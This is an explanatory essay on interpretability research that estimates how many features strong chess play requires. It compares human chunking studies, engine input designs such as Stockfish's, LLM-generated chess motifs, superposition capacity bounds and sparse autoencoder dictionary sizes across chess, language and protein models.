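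The verified features are therefore too few to rule out a total below 768, the number of piece-on-square inputs, but the sample from Maia-3 makes such a low total look doubtful. If only one in eight of its roughly 6,700 describable latents represented a distinct feature that the network uses, those two layers alone would hold more than 800. Researchers could test this by checking a few hundred randomly chosen latents for accuracy, duplication and effect on play.

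## Do human experts and hand-written programs give an independent count?

Researchers chose the sizes of the dictionaries for chess networks, so we can't use those sizes to determine how many features chess needs. Human players and hand-written programs might provide a check that doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. Psychologists have estimated that a chess master knows about 50,000 patterns, and programmers have given game-playing programs from a few dozen to more than 100,000 features. Before comparing these numbers with a network's features, we need to know how people arrived at them.

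### Where the figure of 50,000 came from

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players a position for a few seconds and asked them to set it up again from memory. Gobet (1998) reports in *Expert Memory* that a grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly and the weakest player barely 50%. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the experiment with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. In positions with about 25 pieces, the master correctly replaced about 16, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the others.

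Chase and Simon concluded that chess masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, rather than having better memories in general. Each chunk takes up only one place in short-term memory, so a player who remembers 20 pieces but can hold only five items must be storing about four pieces in each chunk.

Chase and Simon timed the players to find where one chunk ends and the next begins. When players copied a position that stayed in view, they usually placed the pieces they had seen in a single glance less than two seconds apart. Chase and Simon therefore treated pieces placed from memory less than two seconds apart as one chunk.

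This method shows the chunks a player uses in one position, but not how many the player has stored. To estimate the total, Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program called MAPP in 1973. MAPP ran groups of pieces through a series of tests to find matching patterns in its long-term store, then kept pointers to those patterns in a small short-term memory. It recalled more than a strong club player but less than a master. They extrapolated from its results to estimate that matching a grandmaster would take 10,000 to 100,000 patterns. Other authors usually quote this range as 50,000.

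The estimate is therefore the size of a program's list of patterns, and small changes in recall have a large effect on it. In later simulations, recall closely followed the formula

recall = a + b × log(number of patterns)

Chase and Simon's chess master correctly replaced 62% of the pieces in one set of positions and 81% in another, which had no exchanges under way. If each tenfold increase in patterns adds 20 percentage points to the score, matching the second score would take nearly nine times as many patterns as matching the first.

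### Holding's objection

The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that 50,000 was far too high. Gobet and Simon (1998) report in *Expert Chess Memory* that he thought as few as 2,500 chunks could explain the recall results if a chunk records how pieces relate to one another but not where they stand.

A castled white king often stands on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a castled black king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. The same shape can occur on the other side of the board, with the kings on b1 and b8. A player needs four chunks to cover these cases if chunks record both colour and location, but only one if they ignore both. To reduce 50,000 chunks to 2,500, each general chunk would have to replace 20 specific ones on average.

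Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, pointed out that the meaning of a pattern can change when it moves. On an otherwise empty board, a bishop on e3 protected by a pawn on d2 controls nine squares. If we move both pieces three files to the right and four ranks up, the bishop is on h7 and controls only one. A player who recognised only "pawn protects bishop" would still have to work out what the bishop could do.

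### The mirror-image experiment

Gobet and Simon tested Holding's idea by comparing ordinary positions with three kinds of mirror image. One swapped the two players' setups, so that a pattern on White's side appeared on Black's. Another reversed left and right, and the third did both. All three kept the relations of attack and defence between the pieces. If chunks record only those relations, players should remember every version equally well.

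They first ran the test on a program that always stored each pattern's location. The program learned from grandmaster positions by looking at 20 random squares in each and storing groups of nearby pieces. They tested it at 14 stages of learning, up to 70,000 stored patterns, on 50 new positions in all four versions. Averaged over the stages, it recalled 65.4% of the pieces in normal positions, 63.2% with the sides swapped, 53.3% with left and right reversed, and 52.5% with both changes. In each version, recall rose with the logarithm of the number of patterns.

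Reversing left and right hurt the program because players usually castle kingside. In a database of 10,500 games, about 8% of kings were on the queenside after 20 moves. Reversing the board moves most kings and the pieces around them to the queenside, so fewer of the stored patterns match.

Gobet and Simon then gave the test to 25 players, who saw each position for five seconds. The table combines the two versions that keep left and right and the two that reverse them.

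| | Left and right kept | Left and right reversed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, average of 14 stages | 64.3% | 52.9% | 11.4 points |
| 5 masters | 77.3% | 62.9% | 14.4 points |
| 11 experts | 49.7% | 38.6% | 11.1 points |
| 9 strong club players | 34.5% | 27.5% | 7.0 points |

The players lost 10.3 points on average, close to the program's 11.4. This is good evidence that players' chunks depend on where the pieces stand. The masters recalled 81% as much on reversed boards as on the others, but this doesn't show that they used general chunks, because the program recalled 82% as much using only location-specific patterns.

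Experiments by Pertti Saariluoma also suggest that location matters. When he swapped two quarters of a position, players remembered the pieces in those quarters worse than pieces scattered at random. But they remembered boards assembled from quarters of four different games about as well as real positions, as long as each quarter stayed in its original corner.

The evidence on colour is weaker. Swapping the two sides lowered the program's score by only 2.2 points, and the players showed no reliable difference. Even if chunks ignore colour, the estimate of 50,000 wouldn't halve, because MAPP already stored identical white and black patterns as one chunk.

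Gobet and Simon concluded that 50,000 chunks was not excessive. Their experiment removes Holding's main reason for a lower number, but it doesn't measure the number. The program's loss on reversed boards grew until it had about 2,500 patterns, then stayed level up to 70,000. A loss of 11 points therefore fits 2,500 location-specific chunks as well as 50,000. The case for 50,000 still depends on matching overall recall, which requires extrapolation.

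The dispute about location is the same counting problem as feature splitting in SAEs. "Castled king" can be one general unit or four specific ones, just as "passed pawn" can be one latent or a separate latent for each side of the board. The mirror test shows how a player's memory responds when the pieces change location but the relations between them stay the same. Researchers could test a latent the same way, by checking whether it still fires on the mirrored position.

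A person may also have both specific and general chunks. Gobet and Simon accept that masters have some general ones, since masters understand concepts such as a fork. They suggest that specific chunks are useful because players recognise them faster, while a general chunk takes extra time to apply to the pieces on the board. If so, many of a master's 50,000 chunks may speed up play but add little that the master couldn't work out from general ones.

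### Templates, openings and the choice of a move

Gobet and Simon later revised the theory because the original chunks were too small. Chase and Simon's players had moved real pieces by hand, which limited how many they could place in one burst. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) reports that in experiments on a computer, masters and grandmasters had chunks of up to 17 pieces on average. In the new theory, chunks that a player meets often can grow into templates, which have a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and slots for details that vary, such as the placement of a few other groups.

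Gobet and Simon kept the estimate of 50,000 chunks for a master but added several thousand templates. Templates make the total less informative, because one template can describe many positions. If a template has three slots and each can hold any of ten groups, it covers 1,000 arrangements.

Templates also fit better with the years it takes to become a chess master. The theory assumes that a chunk takes about eight seconds to learn, so learning 50,000 chunks would take only 111 hours. Gobet and Simon suggest that a template may take hours to learn. At two hours each, 3,000 templates would take 6,000 hours.

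Masters also memorise openings. In 2011, Philippe Chassy and Fernand Gobet measured how long players at different levels followed known openings in about 76,500 games. From this and an assumed number of alternatives at each move, they estimated that a master has memorised about 100,000 opening moves. We can't add these to the 50,000 chunks, because a chunk can help in many positions and a memorised move only in one. The estimate also reflects how masters prepare more than what chess requires, since a player who could find a good move during the game wouldn't need to have memorised it.

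All the chunk estimates come from memory tests, and remembering a position isn't the same as playing it well. Holding and a colleague found that stronger players were no better at remembering random positions but were better at finding good moves in them. This suggests that skill involves more than recognising the patterns on the board. Gobet and Simon reply that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine while calculating, which a memory test of the position on the board doesn't measure.

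Saariluoma found that players often chose a familiar way to force checkmate even when a shorter but less common one was available, so chunks also seem to affect which move a player chooses. But players combine chunks with calculation, so a network that chooses its moves without a search program may need more patterns than a master does, or different ones.

### How many features did programmers write?

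For a narrow enough task, a short list of features can be complete. In the 1980s, the computer scientist J. Ross Quinlan studied how to tell whether the side with the knight would lose within a few moves in chess endgames with a king and rook against a king and knight. He described 1.4 million positions with 49 yes-or-no attributes, which reduced them to 715 distinct cases, and a decision tree of about 150 nodes classified them all correctly. Another version used 39 attributes and needed a tree of similar size. The count therefore depended on which attributes the programmer chose, even for a task this narrow.

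Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, recognised about 8,000 patterns when it evaluated a position. Its evaluation had 8,150 adjustable values, of which 8,096 were table entries. One idea, such as the value of a rook on a particular file, could take up many entries, so the evaluation contained far fewer than 8,000 separate chess ideas.

Deep Blue beat a world champion with about 8,000 patterns and a search of more than 100 million positions per second, so about 8,000 is an upper limit on the number of patterns needed at that search speed. We can infer much less from this about a network that has to choose a move without searching, because Deep Blue could discover many tactics by playing out the moves.

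In Go, a long list of features was not enough for strong play. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, included a fast move chooser called a rollout policy. This policy added up scores for 109,747 features, nearly all of them small local patterns of stones, and predicted an expert's move 24% of the time. AlphaGo's main policy network took about 1,500 times as long but was right 57% of the time. The network received far fewer kinds of hand-made input, but it could combine them over many layers.

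AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 with almost no hand-made features. Its input was 17 grids of 19 × 19 points. Sixteen showed each side's stones in the latest eight positions, and one showed whose turn it was. It won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Strong play therefore doesn't require people to supply derived features, but the result doesn't show how many the network developed for itself.

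### Why does Stockfish have so many inputs?

Stockfish moved only part of the way in the same direction. In version 16.1, released in 2024, its developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation and relied entirely on neural networks. They still design the networks' inputs, which are many more than the 768 piece-on-square properties.

cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes a network with 41,024 inputs for each side's view of the board. Each input combines the square of a king with the kind and square of another piece, such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". There are 64 king squares and ten kinds of non-king piece on 64 squares. With one spare slot for each king square, this gives 64 × 641 = 41,024.

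Stockfish 14 included the kings among the pieces, which raised the number of input features to 45,056, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The current design halves this number by mirroring the board when necessary, so that the king always stands on the same half. Stockfish therefore uses the same features for a position and its left-right mirror image, while human players seem to treat the two as different.

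Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) reproduces the developers' description of the threat inputs in Stockfish 18, each of which represents one piece attacking a square occupied by another. On an empty board, a queen can attack one square from another in 1,456 ways, a rook in 896, a bishop in 560, a king in 420, a knight in 336 and a pawn in 84, for a total of 3,752. The attacker can be white or black and the target can be any of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 3,752 × 2 × 12 = 90,048 threats, of which Stockfish uses only some.

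| Inputs | Number |
|---|---|
| One piece on one square | 768 |
| King's square with another piece, 2021 | 41,024 per side |
| The same with kings included, version 14 | 45,056 per side |
| The same with the board mirrored, current design | 22,528 per side |
| One piece attacking another, upper limit | 90,048 |

None of these inputs adds information about where the pieces stand. The long list reduces the computation the network has to do, which matters because Stockfish can search more than 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware, so its network has to be small and fast. A designer can therefore add inputs to reduce computation, even though what chess requires stays the same.

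The threat inputs had a small effect on strength. In one test with long games, the version with threat inputs won 7,417 games, lost 7,110 and drew the rest, a gain of about 4 Elo points. This gain is net of any slowdown from the additional inputs, but we would still expect a much larger one if the old engine had been missing tens of thousands of important features. The old network may already have computed many of the threats, or the search may have found them.

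Later changes also show how much the number depends on engineering. In February 2026, the developers removed the inputs for threats to kings, which made the network 13 MB smaller, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026). In April, they added at most 160 inputs for pawns with another pawn directly in front of them, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (2026). The new version gained about 1.4 Elo points in a test of about 124,000 long games, but its network was also newly trained, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the new inputs.

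### Language models that write chess features

Language models can now write lists of features that once took programmers months. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) introduced BinProp, a method for finding such features. A language model proposes a motif, which is a short program that returns true or false for any chess position. BinProp tests the motif on 100,000 positions that favour the player to move and 100,000 that favour the opponent, then gives the model feedback. Each model gets 100 attempts.

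BinProp scores a motif by the gap

Δ = (share of winning positions where it is true) − (share of losing positions where it is true)

For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp accepts a motif only if its gap is above one point. If more than 70% of the winning positions where a new motif is true also satisfy an existing motif, BinProp replaces the existing motif if the new one has a larger gap and otherwise rejects the new one.

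Eight language models produced 192 motifs in total, from 11 for Kimi-K3 to 44 for GPT-5.5. The total includes repeats across models, since most wrote some version of "ahead in material" and "has two bishops against fewer". All eight worked from the same chess positions, so the fourfold range reflects how they divide up chess knowledge and how well they search for motifs.

The two thresholds also keep the number low. A motif's gap can't be larger than the share of winning positions where it is true, so BinProp rejects any pattern that occurs in less than 1% of them, even if every position with that pattern is winning. This excludes the rare patterns that may matter most for the claim that strong play needs many features. The overlap rule usually rejects special cases of broader motifs, such as "a rook ahead" when "ahead in material" is already on the list. BinProp rejected 34 of Qwen3.5's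 100 attempts because of overlap, so a looser rule could have made that model's list much longer.

Press and Golubev tested whether the motifs capture useful chess knowledge. They gave each motif a generalisation score, based on how well it separates good continuations from bad ones in positions outside the model's training data. They then drew many sets of ten motifs and trained a simple evaluator on each set, with one weight per motif. For pairs of continuations from the same position, they measured how often the evaluator gave a higher score to the one starting with Stockfish's best move. Evaluators trained on sets with higher generalisation scores did this more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

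This is fairly good evidence that the more general motifs carry real chess knowledge. But the correlation compares sets of ten with one another, so it doesn't show that ten motifs are enough to play well. Ten yes-or-no answers have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so an evaluator of this kind can give at most 1,024 different scores across all chess positions. The test positions were also quiet, with no check or immediate tactic to win material, so they provide little evidence about how many features tactics require.

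The motif sets leave a lot out. The best model, Fable 5, averaged a generalisation score of 0.296 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Press and Golubev used the correct answers to pick the best motif from all eight models for each position, the average rose to 0.66. Some of that rise is luck, because the same selection raised the score of motifs that the models wrote without BinProp from 0.079 to 0.429. Still, the combined lists probably contain useful knowledge that no single list has.

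A motif can also contain many features. Press and Golubev allow up to 12,000 characters of code per motif, and 19 of Fable 5's 20 motifs combine several chess ideas. One motif can be true because of a profitable capture, pressure on a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king, if certain conditions on material and safety also hold. A network that learned this motif would have to compute captures, passed pawns and attacks first, so a list of 20 motifs may require far more than 20 derived features.

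## Does a narrow network hold fewer features than a general one?

A language model doesn't necessarily hold more features than a network that only plays chess, even though it also handles recipes, court rulings and computer code. We could be certain that it holds more only if it also had every feature of the chess network. It may lack some of them, because a chess network can use its whole width for chess and draw distinctions that a general network doesn't need. We would have to measure which network holds more in total, and the published numbers are much weaker evidence on this than they seem.

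### How many features fit into a layer

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how wide a layer must be to store m features when at most k of them are present at once. Suppose every feature's direction has length one. A linear reading along a feature's direction then gives that feature's strength plus a contribution from every other feature present, in proportion to how much the two directions overlap. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, k features can shift a reading by at most kμ. To distinguish a present feature (strength 1) from an absent one (strength 0), this shift must be below one half, so μ must be below 1/(2k).

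Two random directions in a layer of width d typically overlap by about 1/√d. Halving the permitted overlap therefore takes four times the width, which is why the required width grows roughly with the square of k. A nonlinear method can look for the combination of features with the smallest total strength that reproduces the activations, and it gets by with much less width:

- linear readout: d grows roughly as k² × log m
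- nonlinear readout: d grows as k × log(m/k)

The nonlinear result comes from compressed sensing, a field of signal processing. Garg and colleagues proved that no choice of directions avoids the nearly quadratic growth for linear readout. Applying a cut-off to the linear reading, as the next layer of a network might, doesn't avoid it either. But in both formulas m appears only inside a logarithm, so for a fixed k, adding a fixed number of dimensions multiplies the number of features that fit.

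The table works this out for a layer of width 512.

| Features present at once | Linear readout, guaranteed | Nonlinear readout, if the constant is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 | 8 × 10^55 |
| 8 | 512 | 630 trillion |
| 16 | 512 | 140 million |
| 32 | 512 | 95,000 |
| 64 | 512 | 3,500 |

The linear column uses the constants in Garg and colleagues' proof. For 8 or more features, the proof guarantees fewer than 512, but a layer can always give each feature its own dimension, so the table gives 512. These are guaranteed minimums, and a real layer may hold more. The theorem for nonlinear readout does not specify a constant, so the table assumes it is 2.

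A chess game starts with 32 pieces, so a network with a feature for each combination of piece and square has at least 32 features present at the start. With that many present, a layer of width 512 is guaranteed linear readout of only 512 features. Yet there are 768 combinations of piece and square, and Karvonen and colleagues' linear probes read the contents of the squares almost perfectly from ChessGPT, which has that width. This is possible because the guarantee covers every set of 32 features, including a board with 32 white queens, while ChessGPT only has to represent positions from real games. It can safely use overlapping directions for "knight on f3" and "bishop on f3", which never occur together. The rules of a narrow game may therefore let a layer store more features than the worst-case guarantee.

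### Computing features takes more room than storing them

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored. Adler and Shavit (2024) showed in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features takes far more capacity than storing them. They considered networks that combine features in pairs, as when "this knight move gives check" and "this knight move attacks the queen" together make a fork. The weights have to specify which combination appears at which output. Since m combinations can appear in m! orders, the weights must hold at least log₂(m!) bits.

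A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. At 16 bits each, they hold about 4.2 million bits, enough to specify roughly 250,000 combinations. A group of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although it can store a number that grows exponentially with n. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit, and conclude that a network's parameter count is a good estimator of how many features it computes.

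We can't compare Leela with a language model just by looking up their sizes. As Shi and colleagues point out, Adler and Shavit's limit applies to an architecture that must be able to produce any list of combinations when somebody changes its weights. A network that needs only one particular list can be much smaller if the list has a pattern. For the fixed task of combining every feature with every other, one construction needs a width that grows with roughly the fourth root of the number of outputs, while Adler and Shavit's limit requires about the square root. The construction's logarithmic factors are too large for it to give a practical estimate for a real network. Chess has many patterns of this kind. For example, a knight moves in the same way from every square.

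Shi and colleagues also describe a proof that a wide enough layer with suitable random weights makes all such pairs readable. The 768 piece-on-square properties form 294,528 pairs, and a researcher could in principle read every one from an untrained layer. A count of readable features can therefore be very high without reflecting anything the network has learned.

These limits are too high to show how many features chess needs. The limit of 250,000 for a single table of weights is five times the 50,000 patterns a chess master is usually said to know, and more than 300 times the number of piece-on-square inputs. The limits also depend on the network's size, not on what it has learned. ChessGPT, Othello-GPT and the small language model Pythia-70M all have a width of 512, so the same formulas apply to all three.

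### Millions of latents for text, thousands for chess

The ratio between the sizes of published text and chess dictionaries depends almost entirely on which dictionaries we choose. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained a dictionary with about 33.5 million latents for a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and researchers at OpenAI trained one with 16 million for GPT-4. The dictionaries for chess networks are much smaller, with between 4,096 and 16,384 latents.

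| Text | Chess | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer | ChessGPT, one layer (4,096) | 8,200 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer | Leela, one dictionary (16,384) | 2,000 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer | Leela, all 30 dictionaries (491,520) | 68 |
| GPT-2 Small, one layer (98,304) | Leela, one dictionary | 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, one layer (16,384) | Leela, one dictionary | 1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, one layer | Leela, all 30 dictionaries | 0.03 |

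The figure for Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with nine billion parameters, comes from *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026). The comparison in the first row is as unsound as the one in the last, because both use numbers that researchers chose before training, for different purposes and with different budgets. Karvonen and colleagues could train one of their board-game SAEs in under a day on a single graphics processor. Google researchers trained dictionaries at every layer of two Gemma 2 models and a few more for a larger model, which together took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3.

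Newer dictionaries for language models aren't always larger either. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a transcoder with a total of 10 million latents across all 18 layers of a model, fewer than Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary had for one layer.

Dictionary sizes are just as arbitrary for specialist networks outside games. *InterPLM* (2024) used 10,240 latents for a protein model with eight million parameters and a layer width of 320. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a dictionary of 16,384 latents for a protein model with six billion parameters and a width of 2,560. The larger model has 750 times as many parameters, but its dictionary is only 1.6 times as large. Shi and colleagues list a dictionary of over 20,000 latents for one layer of a network that simulates fluid flow, more than any single dictionary for Leela.

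Counting only the interpretable latents doesn't help much, because the lists of them are incomplete. Adler and Shavit put the number of interpretable features found in Claude 3 Sonnet at about 12 million, and they quote Templeton and colleagues on how complete that list was: "We think it's quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short." The lists for chess networks are incomplete too. The ratio between two such counts matches the true ratio only if both lists miss the same share of features.

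Percentages can also mislead, because they depend on the size of the dictionary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* found that a smaller share of latents passed its tests in Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 9B, and suggests that one reason may be that the Llama dictionary was twice as large. If 1,000 latents passed in each, the share would be 6.1% of 16,384 but only 3.1% of 32,768. Splitting can lower the share further, because each piece of a split feature has a weaker effect and may fall below the threshold.

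### Does splitting stop when the subject is narrow?

A narrow subject has only so many things to represent, but a larger dictionary can almost always split them into more latents. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial test of this by Makelov and others, on two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Although two latents should be enough, one for each cloud, a dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for every sparsity penalty up to a fairly high value. The extra latents can describe the random scatter within each cloud.

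Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026), in *Med-SegLens*, found something similar in specialist networks that divide brain scans into regions. The networks trained on tumour scans have only four classes: three parts of a tumour and the background. The researchers trained SAEs with dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times the width of a layer. The smallest dictionaries produced broad latents that were harder to interpret, while in the largest, features split into smaller pieces and a much larger share of the latents never fired.

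They settled on 16 times as the best compromise. Even at this size, each kind of tumour tissue had several latents, which differed in the position, size, shape or depth of the tissue they responded to. The growing share of dead latents could mean that the SAE was running out of things to represent, but the number of live latents can rise at the same time. For example, if 10% of latents are dead in an SAE with 16,000 and 40% are dead in one with 32,000, the number of live ones rises from 14,400 to 19,200. Dead latents are also a common fault of SAE training, including in language models.

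The clearest case of levelling off comes from *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026), which studied a small transformer that forecasts time series. Its SAEs ranged from half to four times the layer's width. The largest reconstructed the activations better than the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the forecasts on eight standard benchmarks. According to Shi and colleagues, the average change was 0.214%, and large parts of the dictionary stayed inactive. The paper concludes that this network doesn't need superposition to forecast well.

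Forecasting of this kind plausibly needs few features, but a weakness of the experiment is that strongly amplifying the ten most active latents also had a negligible effect on the forecasts. If the forecasts hardly depend on this layer, they will change little however many of its features the SAE misses. The result would be more convincing for a layer that the network clearly relies on.

Protein models are a closer parallel to chess. Like chess, proteins have a small alphabet, about 20 kinds of amino acid, but the number of possible chains is enormous. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) checked latents against 476 labelled biological concepts. For a model with three billion parameters, SAEs with 20,480 latents had at least one good detector (an F1 above 0.5) for 233 of the concepts. One of these SAEs produced 2,461 pairs of a latent and a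 concept it detects, or about 11 per concept covered. Some of these latents may detect real subtypes, but having so many per concept suggests that splitting occurs in protein models just as it does in language models.

*SAEBench* (2025) measured absorption in language models as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption got worse for every kind of SAE tested, though only slightly for the Matryoshka design, which trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones so that the general latents must also work without the specific ones. The same measurement on a chess network would show whether absorption worsens more slowly when the subject is narrow. The medical and protein results show only that a narrow subject doesn't prevent splitting.

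### Can relative counts be right when absolute counts are wrong?

Bereska and colleagues argue that effective features allow valid comparisons between networks under the same SAE settings, even if they don't give an absolute count. A constant error in the counts would not change which network has more features. They have some evidence from 100 toy networks, which they trained to pass 20 features through five neurons. The features were common in some networks and rare in others. The SAE counts had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the networks' weights. But all of these networks had the same simple design, with features stored as plain directions, so there was little reason to expect the SAEs' error to differ between them.

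The protein study is a harder test. It also included a model with only eight million parameters and used the same dictionary size and number of active latents for both models.

| | Large model | Small model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts detected, Matryoshka SAE | 233 | 72 | 3.2 |
| Concepts detected, TopK SAE | 233 | 95 | 2.5 |
| Latent–concept pairs, Matryoshka SAE | 2,677 | 287 | 9.3 |
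| Latent–concept pairs, TopK SAE | 2,461 | 844 | 2.9 |

A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents active. The large model is ahead on both measures with both kinds of SAE, so the order looks reliable, but the size of the lead doesn't. The large model has over nine times as many pairs with one SAE and about three times as many with the other, because the two SAEs give similar counts for the large model but very different counts for the small one. The measurement error therefore depends on the network being measured, which the argument for relative counts has to rule out.

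When networks differ in width, "the same settings" can also mean either the same number of latents or the same multiple of the width, and researchers can't match both. A dictionary of 20,480 latents is 64 times the width of the small protein model, which is 320, but only 8 times the width of the large one.

Counting SAE latents could even rank a narrow and a general network in the wrong order. Suppose the narrow network has 10 circular features, like those in the modular addition networks, and the general network has 500 features that are plain directions. An SAE with 100 latents would use all of them on either network. With 4,000 latents, the SAE for the general network could use only 500, but the one for the narrow network may split each circle into 60 arcs and use 600. The narrow network would then seem to have more features, although it has a fiftieth as many. Relative counts are most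 reliable between networks of the same design doing the same kind of work, such as chess networks of different strengths, and least reliable between chess and language networks.

### What a fair comparison would involve

Two studies come fairly close to a matched comparison of narrow and broad networks. In one, Ahmed and colleagues trained the same architecture separately on four sets of brain scans and applied the same SAE settings to each network. They counted a latent as shared if its directions in the two SAEs had a similarity of at least 0.8. The networks for adult and childhood tumours shared 58.9% of their latents, and those for adult tumours and healthy brains shared 36.1%. The healthy-brain network and the network for tumours in patients from sub-Saharan Africa shared 19.2%.

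So the training data seem to influence which features a network learns. But the dictionaries were all the same size, so the study can't show which network has more features. It also didn't compare networks trained on the same scans from different random starts. Since SAEs trained with different seeds often find different features even in the same network, we can't tell how much of the difference between these networks comes from the patients.

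Bereska and colleagues varied the breadth of the task by training image classifiers to distinguish 2, 3 or 10 classes, with the same SAE settings throughout. They then tested the effect of also training the networks on images altered to cause misclassification. With two classes, this training raised the number of effective features to as much as twice its original value, but with ten classes it lowered the number by up to 60%. They suggest that an easy task leaves a network with spare capacity, which it uses for additional features that protect it against the altered images.

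Each count is relative to the same network's count without the altered images, so the results don't show whether ten classes take more features than two. If, for example, a two-class network went from 10 features to 20 and a ten-class network went from 40 to 16, the narrower network would end up with more. Even so, the experiment suggests that the way a network is trained can change its feature count as much as a large change in the task might.

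ChessGPT would be a good starting point for a direct test, because it reads the text of chess games one character at a time. Researchers could train the same design on endgames with few pieces, complete chess games, a mixture of several board games, and ordinary English, using the same number of characters each time. They would also need chess networks of several playing strengths. A weak chess network may have few features because it hasn't learned much, and comparing it with a good language model would exaggerate the effect of narrowness.

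Using one design also avoids a problem with matching the data. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) compares parts of a protein-folding network using the same amount of data, 8,192 latents and 16 active latents for each dictionary. But it needed a different recipe for the activations that describe pairs of amino acids, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the protein's length. Comparing Leela with a language model would raise a similar problem, because Leela produces 64 activation vectors for each position and a language model produces one for each token. The same number of vectors would therefore cover far fewer separate situations in chess than in text.

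For each network, the researchers would train SAEs of many sizes, say from 1,024 to 131,072 latents, using several seeds for both the network and the SAE. Fixing the number of active latents could favour one subject, since a chess position may need more features at once than a character of English. It would be fairer to allow each SAE as many active latents as it needs to preserve a set share of the network's accuracy. The researchers would then count the latents that recur across seeds and change the network's output, merging duplicates and excluding any that also appear in a network with random weights.

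If a bounded game needs only a limited number of features, the count for chess should level off while the count for English is still rising, and it should level off at about the same number for strong and very strong players. If strong play needs a great many features, the chess count should keep rising with playing strength and might approach the count for English. If changing the kind of SAE reverses which of the two has the higher count, then even the comparison between them depends on the SAE used.
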